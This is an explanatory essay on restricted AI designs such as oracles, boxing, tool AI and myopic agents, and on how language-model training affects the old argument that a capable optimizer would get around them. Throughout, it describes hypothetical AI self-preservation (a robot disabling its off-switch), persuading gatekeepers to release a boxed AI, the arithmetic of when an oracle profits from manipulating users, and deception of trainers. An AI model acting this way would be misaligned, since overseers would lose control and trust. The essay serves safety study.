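# How the shift from utility-maximizer models to language models changed the standing of restricted AI designs

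## What are oracles, boxed systems, myopic systems and utility maximizers?

Oracles, boxed systems and myopic systems are restricted designs. They are meant to keep a powerful AI system safe by limiting its actions, outputs, knowledge or goals, so that its makers don't first have to give it good values. An oracle only answers questions. A boxed system can affect the world only through a narrow channel that people supervise. A myopic system has no goals beyond its current task.

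Proposals for restricted AI designs go back at least to the early 2000s, and for about twenty years many of the people most worried about advanced AI thought little of them. They argued that one kind of machine, the expected-utility maximizer, would find a way around any restriction if it were clever enough. Language models, which underlie today's AI assistants and agents, come from a rather different process.

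### The expected-utility maximizer

An expected-utility maximizer is an idealized agent that scores every possible state of the world and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. The scores come from its utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. The rule for choosing is:

choose the action a that maximizes Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

The sum runs over all outcomes, and P(outcome | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action a. The agent's choice depends only on these probabilities and U, so anything the designers intended but failed to write into U has no effect on the choice.

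The computer scientist Steve Omohundro liked to explain the consequences with a chess-playing robot. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the robot's utility is the number of games it wins this year, and that there is a 10% chance its owner will switch it off before it wins any. If it leaves the off-switch alone, it wins 1,000 games with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1, for an expected utility of 900. If it disables the switch first, it has time to win 20 fewer games, but the chance of a shutdown drops to 1%, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 980, or about 970. The robot therefore disables the switch, although its utility function has no term for the switch or for survival. It would leave the switch alone if disabling it meant giving up more than about 91 games.

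In the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used a theorem from economics to argue that real AI systems would come to resemble utility maximizers. He said the theorem shows that an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. He argued that an AI that could inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious about the pressure towards consistency. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and may save itself effort.

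The robot's concern for its switch is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. The reasoning hardly depends on the final goal, because an agent that still exists next year can usually do more for its goal than one that does not, and energy, matter and computing power are useful for almost anything. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis and applied it even to goals that look modest. An agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for them. He added that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks the technology to expand easily,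 or if rivals have already taken the available resources. His case for self-preservation also starts from an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future", so the argument that an agent would disable its switch does not apply to one without such a goal.

### Restricting the channel, the output or the goal

Containment, or boxing, restricts an AI's channels to the outside world. In the proposal Yudkowsky set out in 2002, the AI stays in sealed hardware and can affect the outside world only through one line of communication to its original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. An example is a computer in a locked room with a single text terminal. Boxing makes no assumption about the system's goals and is meant to protect people if the system is hostile.

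An oracle is restricted in the kind of output it gives. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A chemist might ask an oracle which of a hundred compounds is most likely to bind to a certain protein. The oracle names one, and the chemist decides whether to order it. The two restrictions can easily be combined, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treat physical boxing as one way to control an oracle. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

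People disagreed about what kind of system an oracle would be. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum that hosted much of this debate, reports a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, based on a draft by Daniel Dewey. One of its types is the "predictor", a system that takes in a body of data and returns a probability distribution over possible future data. Language models, which later became the core of the most capable AI systems, come close to this description at the end of their first stage of training. The taxonomy classes predictors as "non-AIs" because, under its definition, an AI has goals, and a system that only answers questions has none.

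In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the idea that advanced AI will have a central utility function "seems to be simply assumed" (quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*). He proposed thinking instead about tool AI, software that displays information or plans for a person to use but does not act on them. His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

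Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in one instruction. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool reports it, along with the likely intermediate results and the alternatives that also scored well. A tool, like an oracle, is restricted in the kind of output it produces. But Karnofsky took the oracles then under discussion to be agents with utility functions, either locked in a box or carefully built to "wish" to be helpful. A tool has no such wish, so there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone. It can still be wrong, for instance by misreading a question and ranking a poor answer first.

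A reader commenting under the passage replied that agents are faster and more capable than tools, so people would hand over more and more of the execution to them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, makes much the same objection in its title. The objection has held up well as a forecast of what developers would do, but it does not address Karnofsky's other claim, that a tool would be safer for as long as people were content to use one.

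Myopia restricts the goal. LessWrong defines the extreme case as an agent that optimizes only for the current query and makes no attempt to influence anything later. *Open Problems with Myopia* tests for this with a button that gives a reward of +1 if pressed in this episode (one self-contained round of the task) and −10 in the next. An agent that adds up its rewards over both episodes won't press the button, because it would lose 9 overall, but a myopic agent counts only the +1 and presses it. Myopia would be a defect for most purposes, but it is attractive because deceiving one's overseers or fighting for control of an off-switch usually means giving up something now for a larger gain later. An agent that never makes such trades lacks the forward-looking goal from which Bostrom's argument starts.

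Writers use "myopic" for systems that don't think about the future, systems that don't value it, and systems that aren't trained on the consequences of their outputs. A system can be myopic in one of these senses but not another. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that short-sighted training might produce short-sighted reasoning but does not guarantee it. *MONA* (2025) presents a way to train agents on immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, and likewise notes that these agents can still learn behaviour that works over longer periods.

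### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and running the network again. Developers usually train such a model in several stages. The training signal, which determines how the network's internal numbers change, comes from a different source in each stage, and this difference matters a good deal for the old argument.

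In pretraining, the signal comes from existing text. Developers collect an enormous body of writing and adjust the network to make each actual next token as probable as possible, given the tokens before it. Following *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the quantity to maximize, averaged over the collection, is:

Σ log P(token t | tokens 1 to t − 1)

If a document reads "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, that token contributes log 0.6, or about −0.51, to the log-likelihood. Increasing the probability to 0.9 raises the contribution to about −0.11. The document stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model cannot improve its score by making a prediction come true.

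A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI closed much of that gap with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT,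 to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

Here the signal is human judgement, or a network's imitation of it. A rater reads an answer and says whether it looks good, but usually nobody follows the advice to see what happens. Developers now repeat the process as models and policies change, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and sometimes a language model replaces the human rater. Using a model makes feedback cheaper but risks passing on that model's biases.

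Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results its outputs bring about, such as a passed test or a finished task. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts this with training on human feedback, where a learned model of people's preferences judges the output instead of a program that checks the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a clear example. For an experimental model called R1-Zero, the developers skipped human demonstrations and trained the pretrained model directly on problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the code against test cases, and training made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded putting the reasoning between the right tags, but the reward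 did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

When a model is trained to solve equations, its answer is only text, and the program that grades it changes nothing else. Training for agents also rewards a model for the effects of its actions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training a model to fix faults in real software projects, where it could spend up to 200 turns reading files, editing code and running tests before receiving a reward. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training across more than 150 simulated domains of online services, where part of the reward depended on whether a database or environment ended up in the right state. In this kind of training, an action on turn 3 can lead to a reward on turn 90 because of what it changed in between. This is much closer to the chess robot's situation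 than predicting the next word of a finished document is.

### From the first boxing debates to the agents of 2026

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, played a boxed AI in two typed conversations and both times persuaded the person guarding the box to let him out. He announced the results that July in *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) but kept the transcripts secret. He called the results anecdotal evidence, but they became the pessimists' best-known story. Omohundro presented his chess robot in 2008. Bostrom's convergence thesis, the paper on controlling oracles and Karnofsky's defence of tools all appeared in 2012, and by 2021 contributors to the same online debate were working on myopia. The machines had changed by 2022, when InstructGPT appeared, a text predictor that people had trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1, trained with rewards for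 correct results, followed in January 2025, and by 2026 developers were training agents over hundreds of steps. The argument against restricted designs applies to a system that has a stake in the world, knows it is restricted, can get round the restriction and has an output channel rich enough to do so. Pretraining on text does not obviously give a system that stake, and training on outcomes may restore it. It is still unclear whether the old argument was about the wrong kind of machine or whether language models have only delayed the point at which it applies.

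## Why did a utility maximizer seem able to defeat any restriction?

People usually put forward the case against restricted designs, the circumvention argument, as a single intuition, but it needs four premises.

1. Stake: the system scores some states of the world above others, and the restriction keeps it from states that score higher.
2. Awareness: the system's model of the world includes the restriction.
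3. Ability: the system can find a way round, with a good enough chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile.
4. Channel: the outputs its makers allow are rich enough for the attempt.

If all four conditions hold, a utility maximizer will get around the restriction, because doing so is one of its available actions and has the highest expected utility. If any condition is missing, that conclusion doesn't follow. A route planner has no stake in whether the driver takes its route. A chess program that models only the board can't plan around an off-switch. A prisoner may want to escape and know where every guard stands, but be too weak to get past them. Computers sealed in concrete have no channel to the outside world, whatever they compute. A system might still break a restriction by accident, without modelling it, but testers have a fair chance of finding such a fault because nothing is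 trying to hide it.

The premises of the argument seemed to hold automatically for a utility maximizer. By definition, it has a stake in defeating any restriction that limits its utility. Calling it "sufficiently intelligent" assumes that it is aware of the restriction and able to defeat it. It also has a channel to act through, because its makers want to get something out of it. People could therefore reach the conclusion without examining a particular system, and for most of the debate no such system existed.

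### Fast prisoners and oracles with goals

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made an early version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's time, or a few minutes of the masters', the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

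This is a decent argument that the prisoner would be able to escape, and it shows how much can be communicated through a narrow channel when one side has centuries to compose each message. But it gives no reason to think the prisoner would want to escape. The reader is told to imagine being the prisoner, and so assumes a human's wish to get out. A fast thinker with no preference about where it is could spend the 228 years improving its advice.

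Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an oracle, an AI that just answers questions, "needs goals in order to decide how to think", although people who propose oracles often say they wouldn't need any. To answer a hard question, a system has to choose what information to gather, which lines of reasoning to follow and which of a vast number of possible replies to give. Very few arrangements of a computer's memory do this well, so something must steer the system towards them. People overlook the steering because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though it depends on a trained brain and a watch bought for the purpose. Yudkowsky concluded that the goal of answering questions would lead to subgoals of acquiring information and improving the oracle's own code.

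A system almost certainly needs a powerful search to give good answers, but it can search for them without having a preference about the state of the world. A program that looks for the shortest route compares routes, and it never compares a world containing more computers with a world containing fewer. A system gains a stake in the state of the world when its search also covers its own actions, such as acquiring more hardware. Yudkowsky's oracle does search over such actions, because he assumed that it would plan its own learning and rewrite itself. An oracle that other people had built and supplied with data might not. He treated the difference between a goal and an "optimization pressure" as a quibble about terminology, but his disagreement with Karnofsky four years later was largely about that difference.

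*Dreams of Friendliness* also considers the obvious fix of giving the oracle infinite negative utility for any effect on the world other than its answers. But a running computer always has other effects. Current flows, a disk spins, and the disk's gravity pulls very slightly on everything nearby. Every available action scores minus infinity, so the oracle has no basis for choosing between them. Applying the penalty only to improbable accidents doesn't help, because even a tiny probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity. The designers would have to define which effects count, and a machine can't measure "answering the question as the programmers meant it" from the physics alone. Yudkowsky called the specification a big and nontrivial problem, but did not conclude that an oracle was impossible. He wrote in the comments that he went back to the idea every year or so, because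 Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked himself how much safety it would add.

### Five controls and their weaknesses

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed possible controls in their 2012 paper on oracles. They modeled an oracle as an intelligence module, which predicts outcomes, joined to a utility function, which ranks them. The model therefore assumes from the start that the oracle prefers some outcomes to others. Karnofsky objected to this assumption in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The assumption is still sensible for testing controls, since a control that would hold a capable opponent would also hold a harmless machine. But a control that fails against such an opponent might be adequate for another kind of system.

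They thought physical confinement was the easy part, because engineers know how to isolate a computer and build it without a network connection or motors. But an oracle confined this way may still be able to persuade, bribe or mislead someone who can release it, so good physical security mostly shifts the risk to its conversations with the people who read its answers.

Narrowing the output gives the oracle less to persuade with. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and naming the best of a hundred compounds carries at most about 6.6 bits, while a 2,000-character page can hold 16,000 bits at eight bits per character. Narrowing also makes the oracle less useful, since a chemist can't get a new synthesis, or the reasons behind it, from a single "yes". And small answers add up. A user can get a one-kilobyte program from about 8,000 yes-or-no answers by asking for one binary digit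 at a time.

Resetting the oracle after each answer bears on both its stake in later questions and its channel for influencing them. Erasing its memory stops it from building up a picture of its questioners, but to stop it from caring about later questions, the designers also need a utility function that ends with the current answer. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader worried that an oracle might influence which questions people asked it in future, so as to get ones it could answer accurately. Another replied that it would have no motive to do so if each question made up the whole of its utility function. The response was that many instances might coordinate without communicating, each shaping events so that the others' predictions came true. This requires a much stronger assumption about how the oracle reasons than the original worry did. Even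 after a reset, people remember the last answer and act on it, so an oracle that did care about later questions could influence them through those people.

A virtual world is meant to keep the system unaware of its real situation. The makers run the system in a simulation, watch what it does and hope that it takes the simulation for reality. This protection lasts only until the system works out where it is, and a clever system could find clues in the simulation's shortcuts or in the kinds of problems it contains. It could then behave well just to satisfy its observers. Making the simulation less realistic would limit what the system can learn about the real world, but it would also make the system's answers less useful there.

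Rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm humans, are meant to remove any incentive to do what they forbid. But it is hard to define words like "harm" and "human" so that the system applies them as its makers would. A maximizer follows the rule as written and looks for the highest-scoring action that the wording allows. Rules about physical quantities, such as a time limit or a boundary in space, are easier to define but cover much less of what people care about. Vinge had objected for a different reason. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine clearly inferior to one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machine. This is a prediction about what the makers would do, and it could be right even if the rules worked perfectly.

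The controls can be combined, and a plan that defeats one may fail against another. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but how much safer depends on facts about the oracle that their model doesn't specify.

### When the gamble pays

Suppose an oracle's utility is the number of correct answers it gives to the next 1,000 questions, and it expects to get 900 right if it answers honestly. It could instead try to manipulate its users into letting it choose the questions. If this works, it picks easy ones and gets all 1,000 right, but if it fails, its users switch it off and it gets none. If the probability of success is p, manipulation has an expected utility of 1,000p, which is higher than 900 only if p is above 0.9.

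An oracle with a 50% chance of success therefore answers honestly, even though it has a stake, knows about the restriction and doesn't mind deceiving anyone. The circumvention argument reaches its conclusion by assuming an agent so capable that p is close to 1. But greater ability can also reduce the incentive to deceive. If the oracle would get 990 answers right honestly, it gains less from easier questions, and the threshold rises to 99%.

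The threshold also depends on how often users notice failed attempts. Suppose they notice only half, and the oracle carries on as before after the others. A failure is then worth 450 correct answers on average, and manipulation is the better choice once p exceeds about 82%. If users never noticed a failure, manipulation would be the better choice however small the chance of success.

Time enters because manipulation takes effort that could have gone into answering. Let N be the number of questions that count, q the share the oracle gets right honestly, and c the number it misses while working on its scheme. The gamble pays when

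p > qN / (N − c)

If the scheme costs 50 questions, its chance of success must exceed about 95% for manipulation to beat honesty over 1,000 questions, and about 90.5% over 10,000. Over 500 questions, honesty and a successful scheme both yield 450 correct answers, so manipulation can't come out ahead even if it is certain to work. Resets are based on this arithmetic, as are the later proposals for myopic agents and counterfactual oracles, which try to build the restriction into the goal.

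However, limiting an oracle to a single question does not always give it a short horizon. If its only goal is to be right about one hard theorem, and it has no deadline, it may still gain from acquiring more computers before it replies, much as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The utility function itself has to cover only a short stretch of the future.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

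Karnofsky assessed the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, as a possible recipient of donations. He concluded that GiveWell should not recommend it, partly because the institute assumed that an AI would be an agent with goals. He pointed out that the Omohundro paper people kept sending him defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Because that definition already includes goals, the paper can't show that an AI must have them.

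Karnofsky's alternative was tool AI. He thought that in practically all existing software, programmers could separate calculating the best action from carrying it out. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, buzzed in and answered on television, but it could instead have displayed its leading candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps, as one can to any set of actions, but argued that the program doesn't work by maximizing one.

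Karnofsky answered three objections. The first was that powerful AI would come from a program that rewrites itself, and that such a program would become an agent. He replied that one could run the rewriting for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. The second was that a tool would need to collect data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and report what further data would help and why. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of how to give an AI good goals, and that the remedy was security against such people.

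Karnofsky's underlying worry was about relying on untested theory. He put the chance of disaster from releasing an all-powerful agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its goals, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. A tool would let people experiment first. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that the institute had not answered the point about tools in clear argumentative writing.

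Yudkowsky answered later that year. He argued that the restriction "just make suggestions" was an English phrase for a calculation that nobody had specified. For example, a superhuman plan has far too many details to show, so a tool explaining one needs some criterion for choosing what to tell the user. One obvious criterion is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs about the plan. But a program that chooses its words by predicting their effect on someone's beliefs is optimizing over the contents of a human mind, and it starts to look like an agent whose environment is its user.

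He borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is no cure and that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. A program scored on the accuracy of the user's beliefs can give this answer. If it is scored instead on how good the outcome is for the user, it may say something false because believing it leads to a better result.

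This objection is serious for some tools but barely applies to others. Google Maps uses a fixed routine to draw the winning route. It doesn't choose among maps by simulating their effects on the driver, so it has no hidden optimization over the driver's beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that a fixed routine isn't enough for plans that people can't understand. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, users may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as described. The developer is left with either a simple report that users must take on faith or a helpful explanation that the program has optimized for its effect on them. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* added that even plain directions are risky if they are long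 and obscure enough, because people might carry out a plan to take over the world without realizing it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the calculating step would stay as simple as Karnofsky imagined. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and they did it by inventing new algorithms. A tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than scoring a list of options.

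Karnofsky tried to clarify the disagreement by asking whether one could run AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, using a huge mixture of programs that may represent the world in terms no human could recognize, so it contains nothing that one could print out as "the consequences of this plan". Karnofsky thought that ordinary software developers regularly overcame such problems. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry in Netflix's prize for predicting film ratings, a blend of 107 algorithms, as a program whose conclusions would be hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for understanding them. By this stage they were disagreeing about whether people would be able to understand the inner workings of a capable system, and neither had such a system to examine.

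One commenter in the same discussion called the safety of tools largely an illusion created by English phrasing, but even they did not deny that there was some "safety differential" between a tool and an agent.

### The box games

The role-played box experiments of 2002 bear on one particular ability, persuading a person. Yudkowsky played the first in March against Nathan Russell, who would get $10 if he kept the box shut, and the second in July against David McFadzean, for $20. The only agreed rules were secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky later wrote a fuller protocol and said he had kept to his side of it in both games.

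Under that protocol, the AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Getting the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a dangerous machine doesn't count, although it might be enough for a real AI. These rules make the game harder for the AI player than escape would be for a real AI, but other rules make it easier. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, can't consult friends, and must accept the AI player's word on the result of any test, so if the AI player hands over a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper must accept that it works.

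Yudkowsky later disclosed three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, bringing his total to three wins in five games. One former gatekeeper, who recalled being indifferent to the stakes and curious about the methods, suggested that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a real outside reason to win. Another player, Tuxedage, reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

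So the record consists of a few games between volunteers, several of whom knew each other's reputations. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret and has disclosed only that he used no special trick and did it "the hard way". He said that if he published them, readers would say they would not have been persuaded. He is probably right, but because of the secrecy nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers gave way to an argument that would work on trained staff with something to lose. The games refute the claim that no words could persuade a person who had resolved to say no, but they provide no estimate of how often an AI would succeed, which the oracle in the example needs before it gambles.

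### Safe but useless

The pessimists had a better argument than the games, one that doesn't require the AI to persuade anybody. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a recent restatement by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, begins by conceding that perfect containment is easy. If the computers are buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody is allowed near them, the AI will do no harm, but it won't cure any diseases either. People build such a system to change the world, so they have to leave it some channel for doing so, and the AI can use any channel that is good enough for their purposes for its own.

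Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and its makers hope to get revolutionary technology through her. They need the AI because humans couldn't invent the technology unaided, so Alice will have to take many steps she doesn't fully understand. Even if she is incorruptible and immune to flattery, the AI acts through her, because her job is to follow its instructions.

This is why narrowing the channel seemed a poor tradeoff to people who expected superintelligence. Each reduction in the AI's influence seemed to reduce its usefulness by about as much. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the question is now rather quaint, since developers connect their systems to the internet and let them run code for greater profit, much as Vinge expected.

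The argument works only if Alice's AI wants something that she doesn't. An AI with no such goal could still make mistakes, possibly serious ones, in a detailed answer, but it would have no reason to use the answer to scheme against her. The tradeoff between safety and usefulness also varies more than the slogan "safe but useless" suggests, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. If Alice asks for the prime factors of a 300-digit number, she can multiply them together and test that each is prime, so the AI gains nothing by giving a wrong answer. If she asks for a new organism that eats plastic, she may not learn what else it does until she has released it.

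## Could the restriction be built into the system's goal?

Resetting an oracle protects people only if the oracle's goal doesn't depend on what happens after it answers. Some researchers therefore tried to remove the first premise of the circumvention argument, that the system has a stake in the outcome. They left the idealized optimizer's knowledge and strategic ability intact and looked for a goal it couldn't advance by getting around the restriction.

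### An oracle that earns its reward unread

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume as a worst case that an oracle could give at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximizing oracle would give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove that motive, but it would also remove any reason to answer well.

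Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, can earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. Suppose people want to know F, a company's profit next year. The oracle writes down a forecast, o, and a random device decides what happens to it. Usually the device switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and people read the forecast afterwards. Occasionally it hides the forecast from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the company's results and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the second case an erasure, E. The reward is:

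R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its best average score by stating its actual expectation of F. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If the profit F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast o of 6 always scores −4, while a forecast of 8 scores −16 or 0, an average of −8.

The oracle can affect its expected reward only through its score in the erasure case, so its best forecast is E(F | E), the profit to expect if nobody sees the forecast. A message that would persuade people to open the box can't increase its reward, which is already fixed at zero by the time they read the message. The oracle in the earlier example tried to manipulate its users if its chance of success was high enough, but a counterfactual oracle gains nothing by manipulation even if success is certain,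 provided that it can't influence the random device or the automatic scorer.

The design also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, a company's profit came to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would look for a forecast that comes true once published. Here that is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. In the experiment, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, while its error on public ones did not.

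Few people object when a forecast makes a company richer, but a forecast can also do harm. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing, but would certainly fail if a respected oracle predicted that it would. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions does better to predict failure, because the prediction would make itself true, whereas a counterfactual oracle would give the chance of failure as 5%.

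The experiment confirms that the math behind the incentive is right, but it could hardly test whether the design would restrain a manipulative system. The network had one hidden layer of 128 artificial neurons, and its only input was which company to forecast, so it had no information that anyone would read its forecasts.

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies, because they plan to act on the answer. But for the company's profit, predicting this way makes the published forecast wrong by 1.8. The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only when its answer is hidden. If one answer in a thousand is hidden, it gets feedback on about a thousand of every million questions.

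The questions must also have answers that can be scored automatically. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must run the trial even when an erasure hides the forecast, or there will be nothing to score. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People then lose no real answers, but developers must be able to build a system that plans with a model they have deliberately altered.

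### Answers from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a list, L, from which people have removed anything that might lead to its release. Alternatively, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. If the oracle has to name the share that will perform best over the coming week, the reward could be:

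R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of shares on the list and r(o) is the rank of the one it chose. With 100 shares, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best, about 0.89 for the twelfth best and 0 for the worst.

This oracle can handle questions that nobody could score without acting on the answer. For example, a funder with a list of research projects can finance the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The funder's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective. However, self-fulfilling answers are possible again, since naming a share may be enough to make its price rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer doesn't change when the answer is published.

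A low-bandwidth oracle would still choose an answer that let it escape if its list of allowed answers included one, so the design works mainly by restricting what the oracle can say. The oracle also needs a short-sighted goal, because one that cared about its total reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message across several harmless-looking answers.

Two oracles with one question each could do the same. Suppose people think any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can check the first half by itself, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can check only the whole answer, neither oracle has been rewarded yet when people read the combined message, and both gain if that message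 gets them released.

Both designs assume the oracle has the goal its makers chose. One reader asked Armstrong whether he was just assuming that the AI would "play nice". He replied that people give the oracle its utility function, so in theory they can make that function episodic, meaning it covers one question and nothing later. He added that if they need to train the oracle, they can train it in episodes too.

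This is a fair answer for the machine the pessimists described, whose makers write its utility function. It is weaker for a trained system. Rewarding a system one episode at a time determines which behaviour training strengthens, but the system might learn a different goal that earns the same rewards.

### Agents that count only the next reward

Researchers on myopia tried to extend the short-sighted goal from oracles to agents in general. An agent that discounts the future multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step it has to wait, so it maximizes:

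r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is zero, an agent counts only the immediate reward r₀. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger call such an agent "time-limited myopic" in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021). In the button test they describe, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, so an agent presses if γ is below 0.1.

Their standard example is an agent that imitates a person. A far-sighted imitator might give the person a very simple plan, because someone following a simple plan will be easier to imitate later. A myopic one wouldn't, since doing so would mean imitating the person badly now. But the myopic imitator could still do harm by mistake. It might see someone buy paperclips, conclude that people like to acquire them, and start converting the universe into paperclips.

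Xu and Hubinger then describe ways an agent that does not care about the future might act as if it did. Suppose the agent faces the button at every step, each time as a new self that cares only about its own reward. If all the selves press, each gets +1 for its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, a total of −9. If none press, each gets 0. A self cannot change what its predecessor did, but it may expect that its predecessor, reasoning the same way, made the same choice, and so decide not to press. This reasoning is called superrationality.

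Uncertainty can have a similar effect. If pressing a button takes 10 points from every self after step 1,000, a self that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step expects to lose by pressing. Similarly, a system that can't tell training from real use might deceive its trainers for a benefit it would get only in real use. In another case, the agent can either take 1 point and end the run, or give up 1 point to give its predecessor 10. It might choose the second option because it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist.

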